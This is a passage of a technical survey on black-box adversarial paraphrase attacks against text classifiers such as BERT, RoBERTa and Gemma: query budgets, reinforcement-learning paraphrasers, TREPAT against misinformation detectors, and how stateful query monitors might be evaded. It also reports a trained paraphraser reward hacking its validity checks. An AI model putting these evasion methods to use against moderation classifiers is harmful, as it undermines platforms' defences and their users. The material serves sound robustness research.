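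IMDB is also the most favourable dataset for this comparison. TextFooler tests every word, so it needs more queries for longer texts, whereas the S2B2-Attack's maximum number of queries is the same for all lengths. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports the attack's average number of queries against BERT.

| Dataset | Average length in words | TextFooler's average queries | S2B2-Attack's maximum |
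|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 43 | 357 | 1,000 |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 1,000 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 1,000 |

On AG's News, the S2B2-Attack's maximum number of queries is nearly three times TextFooler's average. It is also about five times the 203 queries per success that the full MAYA needed in Chen and colleagues' tests. Comparing a maximum with averages is fair here because the S2B2-Attack's published algorithm never stops early.

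TextFooler also succeeds more often than the S2B2-Attack. Its success rate against BERT was about 85% on IMDB and 87% on AG's News, calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report before and after the attack. Its altered IMDB texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.86, compared with 0.65 for the S2B2-Attack. On AG's News, TextFooler's average similarity was lower, at 0.57 compared with 0.72. Loose checks on whether the altered texts keep their meaning inflate the success rates of both attacks.

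The other sentence-level attacks may have used far fewer queries than S2B2-Attack, but Moraffah and Liu give no counts for them. In Chen and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, the version of MAYA that rewrote only sentences and clauses averaged six queries per success. The GAN search, by contrast, normally continues until a label changes, so its 38.6% success rate on Yelp implies that the search had some limit on distance or queries. A higher limit would probably have raised the rate.

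Some commercial services would not allow S2B2-Attack's 1,000 queries. *HQA-Attack* (2024) describes tests of a label-only, word-swapping attack on text classifiers from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, where the services' limits allowed only 350 queries per attack. At 20 queries per round, S2B2-Attack would complete 17 of its 50 rounds within that limit.

### Whether a defence would notice the attack

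Moraffah and Liu also claim that defences based on the number of queries won't recognise the S2B2-Attack. They reason that word-level attacks with similar query counts go undetected, so theirs will too. They cite no study showing that those word-level attacks go undetected, and they tested no defence themselves. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view, that monitors can easily detect black-box text attacks, and give this as a reason to reduce the number of queries.

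Many defences look for suspicious patterns in the queries instead of just counting them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries and searching it for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial example. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), most later defences of this type compare each new query with every earlier one and flag it if it is too similar to any of them.

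Much of this research concerns images, and it is hard to predict how well the method would work on paraphrases. The S2B2-Attack sends up to 1,000 rewrites of one text. A sentence encoder could recognise these as related even when they share few words, but ordinary customers also write similar reviews, so a low similarity threshold would produce false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* adds that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes to keep the similarity just below the threshold.

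*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes another defence, which flags a sequence of queries if the classifier's two highest probabilities are almost equal for each query. This could be a problem for the S2B2-Attack in particular, because its loss steers the search towards the point where the label changes. If the search works as intended, more and more of its rewrites should produce the near-equal probabilities that this defence detects.

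### Stated limits and later work

The attack's inefficiency also limits its use in defence. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by including adversarial examples in its training data. With the S2B2-Attack, the defender would have to sample new rewrites in every training iteration, and Moraffah and Liu say this needs a more efficient sampling method.

S2B2-Attack doesn't explain why the attack fails on classifiers built from generative models such as GPT and T5. The search needs only a probability for each class, which some generative models can supply. If the attack fails because such a classifier returns only text, the operator's choice of what to return matters more than the type of model. The question has become more important since 2024 because many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model, and the published experiments don't cover such classifiers.

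Moraffah and Liu published the paper in March 2024 and promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. As of October 2026, they do not seem to have released it, and no one seems to have independently replicated the results, so the inconsistencies in the ablation study remain unresolved. In August 2025, Arizona State University's licensing office began advertising the attack as an invention of Moraffah and Liu, but it presented no new experiments.

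## Paraphrase models trained on the classifier's confidence

The S2B2-Attack starts from scratch with every text. An attacker with many texts could instead use the classifier's probabilities to train a paraphrase model, so that what works on one text changes how the model rewrites the others. Reinforcement learning suits this task. The model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned high rewards.

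In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained a generator on the classifier's confidence, but the generator introduced misspellings as well as paraphrases. Two studies from 2024 apply this training to large pre-trained paraphrase models that rewrite whole sentences.

### From a fall in confidence to a reward

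Roth and colleagues began with a T5 model that could already paraphrase. In each epoch (one pass through the training texts), the model writes one paraphrase of every text, and the victim classifier returns its probabilities. With $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class, the reward for rewriting $x$ as $x'$ is

$$r(x, x') = \max\Big(0,\ \min\big(10,\ 35\,\delta(x, x')\,[\,p_y(x) - p_y(x')\,]\big)\Big)$$

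where $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every validity check and 0 if it fails any of them. An invalid paraphrase therefore earns nothing, however far it lowers the classifier's confidence. The checks include the limits on contradiction, similarity and acceptability from the first section. Two more require the paraphrase to be within 30 characters of the original's length, and forbid it to start or end with a contrast phrase such as "however" unless the original does.

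The classifier gave the film review from the first section a 0.97 probability of being positive, and gave its two rewrites 0.93 and 0.55. If both rewrites are valid, the first earns 35 × 0.04 = 1.4. The second would earn 35 × 0.42 = 14.7, but the cap reduces this to 10.

The reward reaches its cap once the probability has fallen by about 0.29. For this review, that happens at 0.68, where the classifier still predicts positive. The formula has no bonus for changing the label, so a model could in principle earn the maximum reward on every text without any successful attacks. But fine-tuned classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a rewrite that lowers confidence this far probably often changes the label too.

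Roth and colleagues then adjust the model with a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. Write $\pi(x' \mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained writes $x'$, $\rho(x' \mid x)$ for the same probability under the original paraphraser, and $T$ for the number of tokens in $x'$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R(x, x')\,\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(x' \mid x), \qquad R(x, x') = r(x, x') - b(x) - \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi(x' \mid x)}{\rho(x' \mid x)}$$

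Lowering the loss makes the paraphrase more probable when $R$ is positive and less probable when $R$ is negative. Like the S2B2-Attack, and for the same reason, the method needs no gradient from the classifier.

The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of 48 paraphrases of the same text. Roth and colleagues recalculate it after every epoch. Rewards are never negative, so without a baseline they could never make a paraphrase less likely. The baseline also accounts for some texts being easier to attack than others. If the film review's baseline is 4, the rewrite that earned 1.4 becomes less likely, and the one that earned 10 becomes more likely.

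The last term penalises the model for drifting from the original paraphraser, because drifting could make its text incoherent. With $\beta = 0.4$, the penalty is small. If training makes every token of a rewrite ten times as likely as it was under the original paraphraser, the penalty is 0.4 × log 10, or about 0.92, while the reward can be as high as 10. The model can therefore move a long way from ordinary paraphrasing if this lowers the classifier's confidence.

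### Success rates before and after training

Roth and colleagues attacked two sentiment classifiers built on distilled (smaller) versions of BERT and RoBERTa. One classifies film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. The other classifies fragments of financial news from the Financial PhraseBank as positive, neutral or negative for investors. An attack on a text succeeds if at least one of the 48 rewrites is valid and misclassified.

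The result depends heavily on how the model generates its candidates. Sampling picks each next token at random from the likely ones. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences and extends them token by token, and diverse beam search also favors differences between groups of these sentences. The table gives success rates before and after training, using the better of two training temperatures. The temperature controls how random the training paraphrases are.

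| Generation method | Rotten Tomatoes, untrained | Rotten Tomatoes, trained | PhraseBank, untrained | PhraseBank, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Low-diversity beam search | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| High-diversity beam search | 24.5% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

With beam search, training raises the success rate by 71 percentage points on Rotten Tomatoes and 77 on PhraseBank. Beam search is the untrained paraphraser's worst decoding method, probably because the paraphraser's most probable outputs are near copies of the original. An attacker without a trained model would choose a better method, but training still raises the success rate by 55 and 67 points over the best untrained result on each dataset.

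The text of the study gives beam search's highest success rates as 61.9% and 82.0%, but two of its tables give 85.5% and 88.1%. Roth and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tables report the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation texts, and Roth and colleagues say results varied substantially between runs. The lower figures may therefore be averages over the runs, or they may come from an earlier draft. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), a short early version of the study, gives no success rates that could settle the question. If the lower figures are averages, an attacker who trains only one model should expect a success rate closer to 62% than 86% on film reviews.

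They also ran several word-level attacks under the same validity checks. BAE-R replaces words with a language model's suggestions, and the strongest attack also adds and deletes words. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per text in parentheses.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE-R | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
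| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

The trained paraphraser clearly beats the attacks that use a similar number of queries. It comes within 3 to 8 points of the strongest attack while using at most about a twentieth as many queries.

A third test used TREC, a dataset of questions labelled by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person or a location. The figures for this test are averages over three runs. The trained paraphraser succeeded on 95.8% of the questions against BERT and 97.9% against DistilBERT, compared with 42.2% and 47.4% for the untrained one. The strongest word-level attack reached 91.2% and 94.1% with 130 to 150 queries.

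No one checked the TREC rewrites by hand, and some of these successes may not be adversarial examples. One changes "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The first question is about a location and the second is about directions, so the correct label has probably changed.

Once trained, the paraphraser no longer needs the victim's probabilities. The attacker can run the validity checks locally and needs only the victim's labels to see which candidates worked. On average, 19.6 of the 48 candidates succeed on Rotten Tomatoes and 27.6 on PhraseBank, so an attacker who submitted one at random, without seeing any labels, would succeed about 41% or 57% of the time.

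### The queries that 48 leaves out

The 48 queries cover only the attack on a new text. During each training epoch, the classifier also scores one paraphrase of every training text, and after the epoch it scores 48 candidates for each training and validation text. For Rotten Tomatoes, with 2,972 training texts and 367 validation texts, this takes about 163,000 queries per epoch. Training can last up to 100 epochs, and one more evaluation runs before it starts, so the maximum is about 16.5 million queries. PhraseBank has fewer texts but allows up to 200 epochs, for a maximum of about 15.1 million.

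Training stops early if the validation results get worse, and Roth and colleagues don't report how many epochs their runs took. An attacker could also reduce the number of queries by discarding invalid candidates before submitting them, since their reward is zero. If training does use the maximum number of queries, though, the attacker would have to attack about 17,800 film reviews to make up for them, because the trained paraphraser uses only 928 fewer queries per review than the strongest word-level attack. The test set contained 359 reviews.

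Scoring the baseline's 48 candidates for each training text takes 87% of every epoch's queries, while scoring the paraphrases that update the model takes less than 2%. Vijayaraghavan and Roy instead used the reward of the model's own greedy output, which is produced by picking the most probable unit of text at every step. That baseline needs one extra query per training text instead of 48. With the same validation procedure, it would reduce the maximum on Rotten Tomatoes to about 2.4 million queries. It might be noisier, however, and training was already unstable.

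### Reward exploits and the human check

A model trained on a reward can learn to increase it through tricks its designers never intended, which is known as reward hacking. Roth and colleagues list many examples from training, using a review that says a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The simplest trick is to contradict the review and say the film hits it. Another is to cut the sentence off before the criticism. The model also repeated phrases, padded the text with "and and and", switched a word into French, inserted phone numbers, and wrote that the film "fails to fail".

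The researchers added the length limit and the ban on contrast phrases because the model had learned such exploits as writing very short sentences and softening reviews with words like "nonetheless". The model still softened reviews after the ban. One negative review in the test set includes the complaint "unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". With beam search, the trained model kept most of the complaint and repeatedly added "but there is something" at the end, which hints at praise without using a banned phrase.

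In a financial example that the dataset labels negative, a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs". One of the trained model's successful rewrites is "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs." An investor could reasonably read that as good news, so the classifier's positive label may be correct. Roth and colleagues observe that the model learns phrases that shift sentiment across many texts and inserts them repeatedly. The candidates are therefore often close variants of one another, and 27 successes out of 48 may amount to only a few different ideas.

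Three of the researchers checked how often rewrites kept their label, without knowing which method had produced each one. They used 41 PhraseBank texts that both the trained paraphraser and the strongest word-level attack had successfully attacked. Of the trained model's rewrites, 59% kept their label, compared with 50% of the word-level attack's. With so few texts, the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. The untrained paraphraser's rewrites all kept their labels, but it had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 texts.

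These rewrites came from a model that used low-diversity beam search, so the 59% doesn't apply directly to the headline success rate of 88.1%. Low-diversity beam search succeeded on about 80% of the PhraseBank texts. An attacker who picks one successful rewrite at random would therefore get one that keeps its label for roughly 47% of all texts, compared with 13% for the untrained paraphraser. On that estimate, training makes the attack about three and a half times as effective, whereas the reported success rates suggest a factor of six. An attacker who reads all the successful rewrites and picks the best could do better.

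The success rate doesn't reflect this problem because it relies on the same validity checks as the reward. If the contradiction detector misses some kinds of contradiction, training steers the model towards them, and the evaluation counts the resulting rewrites as successes. The untrained paraphraser was never optimised to pass the checks, so its outputs that pass them are more likely to be real paraphrases. A fairer test would score the final rewrites using both human readers and checks not used in training. Roth and colleagues accept that their checks are only proxies for human preferences and suggest adding human judgements to the reward.

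### TPRL: trading confidence against meaning

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphraser mainly to find examples that would improve classifiers. Their method, Targeted Paraphrasing via Reinforcement Learning (TPRL), uses FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on paraphrase pairs from seven datasets. To encourage the model to reword sentences thoroughly, they removed pairs that shared too many words or kept them in nearly the same order, which left about 96,000 of 560,000 pairs.

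The second stage uses the classifier's probabilities. The reward for a rewrite is

$$r(x, x') = 0.5\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x')$$

where MI is mutual implication. An entailment model estimates the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original, and MI is the average of the two. Kassem and Saad chose it because embedding-based measures can miss differences that matter. For example, BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar, but neither sentence implies the other.

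Roth and colleagues give an invalid rewrite no reward, whereas TPRL's reward lets a larger fall in confidence offset a loss of meaning. An exact copy of the film review has an MI of about 1 and a probability of 0.97, so its reward is 0.515. Suppose a rewrite does not mention the thin plot, so that the original implies the rewrite but not the reverse, and its MI is 0.5. If it lowers the probability to 0.10, its reward is 0.70, higher than the copy's. A rewrite with an MI of 0 can receive at most 0.5, which is less than the copy receives. When collecting examples to train classifiers, Kassem and Saad also discard any with an MI below 0.5.

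To update the model, they use a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. If $q$ is a token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ measures how much better the token's result was than expected, standard PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(q A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A\big)$$

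where clip keeps $q$ within the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky rewrite can't change the model too much. TPRL also penalises drift from the paraphraser before reinforcement learning. Even so, training collapsed for one combination of classifier and dataset, where the generator never found rewrites that earned a good reward.

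### Attack results and human ratings

Kassem and Saad tested TPRL on classifiers for sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive language. They compared it with SCPN, with their own paraphraser before reinforcement learning, and with StyleAdv, which rewrites a text in five styles such as Shakespeare and tweets. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the texts each attack produced, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

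| Classifier | SCPN | StyleAdv | Paraphraser before reinforcement learning | TPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.4% | 30.6% | 64.4% | 34.8% |
| BERT-large | 70.9% | 30.0% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.5% | 29.3% | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.5% | 28.0% | 89.8% | 40.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.8% | 36.8% | 63.4% | 34.7% |

Reinforcement learning lowers accuracy by 23 to 50 points. These figures are not attack success rates, because they include texts that the classifier might have got wrong before the attack. For example, BERT-base correctly classifies only 53.5% of the original texts in one sentiment dataset, which has five classes. The columns may also cover different texts. RoBERTa-base's accuracy on SCPN's rewrites is 95.5%, which is higher than its accuracy on the original test texts of any of the five datasets. The paraphraser without reinforcement learning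 produced no usable training examples on three of the datasets, so its averages may cover only the other two.

StyleAdv is a stronger attack than TPRL against four of the five classifiers, but its rewrites preserve much less of the meaning. Their average MI is 57% to 59%, compared with about 90% for TPRL's. Human raters judged 100 rewrites from SST-2 and accepted 72% of TPRL's, 51.5% of SCPN's and 32.2% of StyleAdv's.

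Only 36 of the 100 rewrites came from TPRL, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 87%. It is also unclear what the raters judged. Kassem and Saad write that the raters decided whether the sentiment matched, but under the printed instructions they had to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, "fully or partially". A rewrite can share part of a review's meaning and still express the opposite sentiment. The 72% therefore can't be compared directly with the 59% for Roth and colleagues' model, which came from raters who assessed sentiment from an investor's point of view.

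In one published example, TPRL's rewrite of a review keeps the positive label but changes what is being praised. The original review praises *The Bourne Identity* for originality, saying it proves "a fresh take is always possible". The rewrite says the film proves "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which praises it for succeeding without originality.

### Gains from adversarial training

Kassem and Saad added TPRL's examples to the training data and retrained each classifier. Accuracy on the original test texts improved in 19 of 23 comparisons, by about half a point on average, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +2.8 points. Many of the gains are tiny. For example, BERT-base's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 90.88% to 91.15%, which is five more correct answers in a test set of 1,821 sentences.

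Extra paraphrases might help even if they weren't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. On the five-class sentiment data and AG's News, Kassem and Saad also trained classifiers with examples the paraphraser generated before reinforcement learning. TPRL's advantage over these classifiers averages only about a quarter of a point, which is weak evidence that the classifier's probabilities made the examples more useful for ordinary accuracy.

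The retrained classifiers improved by 3 to 13 points on adversarial texts, or about 8 on average, but still misclassified more than half of them. This test does not cover an attacker who trains a new paraphraser against the retrained classifier.

Kassem and Saad call the learned attack universal because examples made against one classifier often improve another when used to train it. BERT-large's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 91.43% to 92.58% after training on examples aimed at itself, and to 93.24% with examples aimed at RoBERTa-base. These gains show that the examples are useful training data for other classifiers. Testing whether they also fool those classifiers would require submitting them without retraining and counting the errors.

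### No comparison with a label-only reward

Both studies compare a paraphraser before and after training, but neither trains one with a label-only reward. The gain from training therefore doesn't show how much the classifier's probabilities help. Some of the gain comes from learning to pass the validity checks, either by writing valid paraphrases or by exploiting flaws in the checks, and this doesn't require the victim classifier's output.

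A label-only version of Roth and colleagues' attack would be easy to build. The reward could be 10 for a valid, misclassified paraphrase and 0 for anything else, with the rest of the training unchanged. The main difficulty would be that most paraphrases would receive no reward at the start, so the model would have little to learn from.

An attacker who sees only labels may not be severely short of successful paraphrases to train on. With sampling, the untrained paraphraser found at least one success among 48 candidates for 30.6% of the Rotten Tomatoes test texts. If the 2,972 training texts are similar, the first round of 48 candidates per text would contain successes for about 900 of them. Probabilities would add information about the texts with no success yet, so they would probably speed up early training more than they would raise the final success rate.

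In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of the reward matters. They trained a word-replacement model against entailment classifiers with three rewards: the fall in confidence, a version rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a version that gives more weight to texts the classifier had been more confident about. None was consistently best. But all three use the classifier's probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether labels alone would have been enough.

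## Rewriting by language models under a limit on queries

Training a paraphraser on one classifier's confidence can take millions of queries. General-purpose language models already paraphrase well, so an attacker can skip the training and use every query to test rewrites. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) tests this approach against misinformation classifiers with a limit of 50 queries per example. Its attack, TREPAT, uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which edits to combine. Przybyła (2024) published a first version under the same title.

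### From whole rephrasings to separate changes

TREPAT first splits the text into fragments, because small language models often leave out parts of long sentences. It splits at line breaks and sentence ends, and then at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters. A language model then writes five rephrasings of each fragment.

A whole rephrasing usually changes more text than is necessary for the attack. TREPAT therefore compares it with the original using the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, which finds the fewest additions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. TREPAT treats neighbouring edits as one change.

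In an example from Przybyła and colleagues, Gemma, an open language model from Google, rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." It replaced "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused", and "discontent" with "unease".

TREPAT discards any change that only adds or only deletes words. Such a change is often one half of moving a phrase to another place, and applying only that half would lose or repeat the phrase. TREPAT also discards changes that affect more than two-thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text.

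The attack then combines the remaining changes by beam search. At each stage, TREPAT adds one more change to the variants it has kept and sends the results to the classifier. It keeps the five variants that most lower the probability of the originally predicted class. MAYA uses the same criterion but keeps only one variant. If TREPAT runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best variant so far. The attack stops when the classifier's label changes.

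Suppose a propaganda classifier gives the food-prices sentence a 0.80 probability of being propaganda. The probabilities below are invented.

| Changes applied | Probability of propaganda (invented) |
|---|---|
| "has caused" | 0.79 |
| "surge in" | 0.74 |
| "unease" | 0.61 |
| "surge in" and "unease" | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.48 |

Three changes produce only seven variants, so an attacker with 50 queries could test them all and would need only the classifier's labels. Its probabilities become useful when there are too many combinations to test.

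TREPAT uses the classifier's probabilities, although the caption of a diagram in the 2025 paper calls the classifier's response a "binary credibility label". The diagram shows a response of 63% credible, and the search could not rank failed variants by their labels. Przybyła and colleagues name the continuous score as the main difference between their experiments and a real platform, where users would typically see only the decision.

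### How far 50 queries go

Przybyła and colleagues chose the limit of 50 queries because estimates of how many posts a social media user may submit range from 10 to 100 a day. This limit leaves little room for a guided search. One rephrasing typically contains about five changes, so five rephrasings of a sentence can supply 25 changes. Testing each change by itself takes 25 queries. Testing a second change added to each of the five best variants could take another 110, but only 25 remain.

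Longer texts make the problem worse. A 700-word news article might have 35 fragments and nearly 900 possible changes, so 50 queries would cover fewer than 6% of them. If TREPAT tests all single changes before combining any, it runs out of queries on such an article before it can use the probabilities, and it succeeds only if one of the changes it tested flips the label by itself.

The results fit this explanation. When the full version of TREPAT fooled BERT on news articles, its rewrites were on average 99.2% similar to the originals, measured by the number of characters edited. In a 700-word article, the remaining 0.8% is about the length of one or two short phrases.

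### How BODEGA scores an attack

Przybyła and colleagues used BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. It has four tasks: detecting propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads, and recognising hyperpartisan news articles. They attacked a BiLSTM, BERT, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, all trained as binary classifiers.

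For each original $x$ and rewrite $x'$, the BODEGA score is

$$B(x, x') = C(x, x') \times S(x, x') \times K(x, x')$$

where $C$ is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. $S$ is the semantic similarity according to BLEURT, a neural network that compares the meanings of two texts. $K$ is the character similarity, which falls as the number of edited characters rises. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the attack's overall score is the average over all texts.

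The first factor in the BODEGA score counts any changed label, even if the classifier had misclassified the original text, so its average is not quite an attack success rate. BODEGA also sets no minimum similarity, so an attack that produces many poor rewrites can get the same score as one that produces a few good ones.

The character factor penalises a paraphrase even when it preserves the meaning. A rewrite that changes the label and has a semantic similarity of 0.9 scores 0.86 if its character similarity is 0.95, but 0.45 if reordering the clauses lowers its character similarity to 0.5.

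### Results with 50 queries

BERT-Attack and BeamAttack are word-level attacks guided by probabilities. BERT-Attack normally uses one query per word to find the most influential words, so Przybyła and colleagues added a version that picks words at random. They also tested TREPAT-simple, which submits whole rephrasings without splitting them into changes or combining changes by beam search. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's label, with the BODEGA score in parentheses.

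| Attack | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Partisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% (0.23) | 30.9% (0.23) | 5.3% (0.03) | 0% (0) |
| BERT-Attack, random words | 34.6% (0.23) | 16.8% (0.12) | 6.3% (0.03) | 11.0% (0.07) |
| BeamAttack | 24.0% (0.17) | 10.1% (0.09) | 3.6% (0.03) | 0% (0) |
| TREPAT-simple | 56.3% (0.16) | 64.4% (0.38) | 17.1% (0.10) | 30.0% (0.26) |
| TREPAT-full | 38.7% (0.23) | 44.4% (0.33) | 14.2% (0.12) | 18.5% (0.17) |

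Text length explains much of the pattern. The propaganda sentences average 24 words, so BERT-Attack can test every word and still have queries left. The news articles average 709 words, so BERT-Attack uses all 50 queries before replacing any words. One of the two TREPAT versions had or tied for the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier.

Przybyła and colleagues also tried limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Both TREPAT versions had better average BODEGA scores than the word-level attacks at limits of 10 to 100. BeamAttack showed an advantage only at a limit of 250. The researchers used the narrowest search that BeamAttack's developers considered reasonable, but they acknowledge that it could probably be adapted better to small query limits.

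TREPAT-full fooled the Gemma classifiers more often than BERT on propaganda, but less often on fact-checking. It changed the label of 49.3% of the propaganda sentences with the smaller Gemma, 39.2% with the larger one and 38.7% with BERT. On fact-checking, the rates were 33.3% for the smaller Gemma, 34.1% for the larger one and 44.4% for BERT. Probabilities can therefore guide an attack on a classifier built from a generative model such as Gemma, a type that Moraffah and Liu exclude for the S2B2-Attack.

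Using a larger language model to rephrase the text did not reliably help. Among six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest had the best scores on rumours and news articles. Asking the model for a style unlike the original's helped a little more. An informal style worked best for text from news sites and Wikipedia, and a formal one for tweets.

Small differences between these attacks may not mean much. TREPAT's success rates against the BiLSTM changed by 2 to 8.5 points between Przybyła's first version and the revised one, while BERT-Attack's stayed the same. The largest change was on news articles, for which Przybyła switched from requesting formal rewrites to requesting informal ones.

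### Whole rephrasings or combined changes

Of the attacks in these experiments, TREPAT-simple comes closest to working without guidance. An attacker who submits finished rephrasings until one fools the classifier needs only the classifier's labels, although TREPAT-simple might still use probabilities to choose where to start a new batch.

TREPAT-simple changed more labels than TREPAT-full in all 16 combinations of task and classifier, by 3 to 36 percentage points and by 16 on average. It also used fewer queries every time. However, its successful rewrites always had lower semantic similarity to the original texts. Against BERT on propaganda, their average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT-full.

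TREPAT-simple and TREPAT-full differ in the size of their edits as well as in their search, so this comparison does not show that probabilities are useless. A whole rephrasing makes about five changes in a single query, while TREPAT-full needs five stages to make that many. TREPAT-simple also seems not to be bound by the limit on how much of the text a change may cover. Its successful propaganda rewrites had an average character similarity of only 0.46. To isolate the effect of the probabilities, a test could use TREPAT-full's small changes but keep five variants at random instead of the five best.

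On propaganda, which version of TREPAT scores higher depends largely on BODEGA's character factor. Against BERT, TREPAT-simple ranks last with the factor but would rank first without it, at 0.30 compared with 0.28 for TREPAT-full and 0.25 for BERT-Attack. On fact-checking and news articles, TREPAT-simple is ahead with or without the factor.

Przybyła and colleagues argue that TREPAT is useful to the operators of classifiers but not to attackers, because it needs a continuous score. This argument holds for the beam search but is weaker for TREPAT-simple, which changes more labels and could probably run on accept-or-reject decisions.

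### What readers preferred

Annotators compared 350 of TREPAT's rewrites with those of the strongest competing attack, without knowing which attack had produced which text. For each pair, they chose which text better preserved the original's meaning and which sounded more natural. The percentages exclude judgements in which the annotator preferred neither text.

| Task | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
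|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Partisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |

When both annotators made a choice, they agreed on meaning in 75% of cases and on naturalness in 63%. The samples for rumours and news articles had only 41 and 44 texts. A preference doesn't mean that the chosen rewrite was good, because annotators were asked to pick one even if the difference was small.

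The examples help explain the preference. TREPAT turned "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" into "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism". BERT-Attack changed "know" to "knows" in the same sentence, which is ungrammatical. In a sentence about Sleipnir, the eight-legged horse of Norse myth, BERT-Attack changed the number of legs to six. TREPAT wrote that the horse "has eight hooves!", which sounds odd but keeps the number right.

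This matters most in fact-checking, where a changed number can change the correct label. BERT-Attack changed one film's age from 8 years to 1 year and another film's release year from 1986 to 1987. TREPAT's typical fault on this task was repetition, as in "an american 1986 american movie", which fits the annotators' lower ratings for naturalness.

Language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which may not suit a text about misinformation. TREPAT's filters remove most of these rewrites, but each removal leaves the attack with fewer changes to try.

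### BeamAttack with thousands of queries

Probability-guided searches can be stronger than they appear under the limit of 50 queries. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) ran BeamAttack on the same tasks with a much larger query budget. BeamAttack finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and, for each one, tries replacements from a masked language model, deletes the word, or leaves it unchanged. It keeps the variants that most lower the original class's probability, collects several successful rewrites, and returns the one closest to the original text by BLEURT score.

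The table compares Fazla and colleagues' results against BERT with those under the limit of 50 queries. The numbers in parentheses are average queries per text.

| Task | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | BERT-Attack, larger budget | BeamAttack, 50 queries | BeamAttack, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% | 70% (80) | 24.0% | 98% (1,373) |
| Fact-checking | 30.9% | 77% (147) | 10.1% | 100% (1,391) |
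| Rumours | 5.3% | 44% (774) | 3.6% | 80% (10,619) |
| Partisan news | 0% | 96% (648) | 0% | 100% (4,328) |

BeamAttack loses to or ties with BERT-Attack when both have 50 queries, and beats it on every task when both have more. Both attacks receive probabilities in every comparison, so how much an attacker gains from probabilities depends heavily on how many queries are left after the search has found which words matter.

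Fazla and colleagues summarise BeamAttack's success rate as over 99%, but by their own count of successful rewrites it is 97.2% across all tasks and classifiers. The lowest rate is 80%, for rumours against BERT.

More queries soon stop raising the success rate. In a small test on 30 propaganda sentences against RoBERTa, keeping 10 variants per stage gave a success rate of 93% with 531 queries, and keeping 20 gave 100% with 1,334. Keeping 100 variants took about 16,500 queries and could not raise the success rate further, but it raised the average semantic similarity from 0.56 to 0.63.

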